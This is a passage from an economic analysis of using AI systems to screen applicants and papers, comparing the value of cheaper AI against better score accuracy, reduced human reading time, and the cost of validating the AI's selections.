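The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. This barely affects a choice in which the AI system is already nearly free. Suppose the director's system costs 5 cents per file, or $1 per place filled, and her time is worth $50 an hour. Since an hour of her time is worth 0.05 standard deviations of quality, $1 is worth 0.001 standard deviations. A 13-fold fall in price would raise her net utility by about 0.0009 per place, and making the system free would add almost nothing more.

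Making the AAAI pilot's AI reviews 13 times cheaper similarly wouldn't change whether the conference should use them. They cost less than $1 per paper, so the whole program cost less than $1 for each of the more than 28,000 people on the conference's committees.

Other improvements would matter far more to the director.

| Change | Effect on net utility per place |
|---|---|
| AI price falls 13-fold | +0.0009 |
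| Correlation of the AI score with value rises by 0.01 | +0.02 |
| Her reading time for a shortlist of 150 halves | +0.075 |
| AI score loses all its noise | +0.29 |
| AI score measures fit as accurately as academic strength | +0.48 |

The shortlist row applies when she uses the AI system as a filter, and the other rows apply when she accepts its choices without reading them. Cheaper computing could help with the fourth row by making repeated readings affordable, but it could help with the last row only if she also has information about fit.

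Cheaper human review could lead her to read all the files she needs herself instead of leaving everything to the AI system. A tool that halved her reading time without making her less accurate would lower the cost from 0.05 to 0.025 per file, just below her break-even cost of about 0.026. A lower price for the AI system could not cause this switch, because it would only make delegation more attractive.

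AI prices matter more when they are close to the cost of the human work. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview in the Philippines costs about $2.48, while an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the supplier. At the highest price, the AI interview costs more, and a 13-fold fall to 23 cents would make it clearly cheaper. At the lowest price, giving every applicant an AI interview would cost the company about $24 for each person still employed after a month. A 13-fold fall would save $22 of this, or 5% to 8% of a worker's monthly wage, but recruiters would still have to review the interviews.

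Checking whether the AI system selects the right people also costs more than running it. Suppose the director gave five of her 50 places to randomly chosen applicants below the cut-off to learn how they would do. Mean quality would fall by about 0.10, which is 100 times the AI system's cost, and she would get only five results a year. For the same cost, she could read 100 randomly chosen files. Her judgments would be less certain than real results, but she would have 20 times as many, and she wouldn't have to wait years to learn whether the score was missing people like Tomas.
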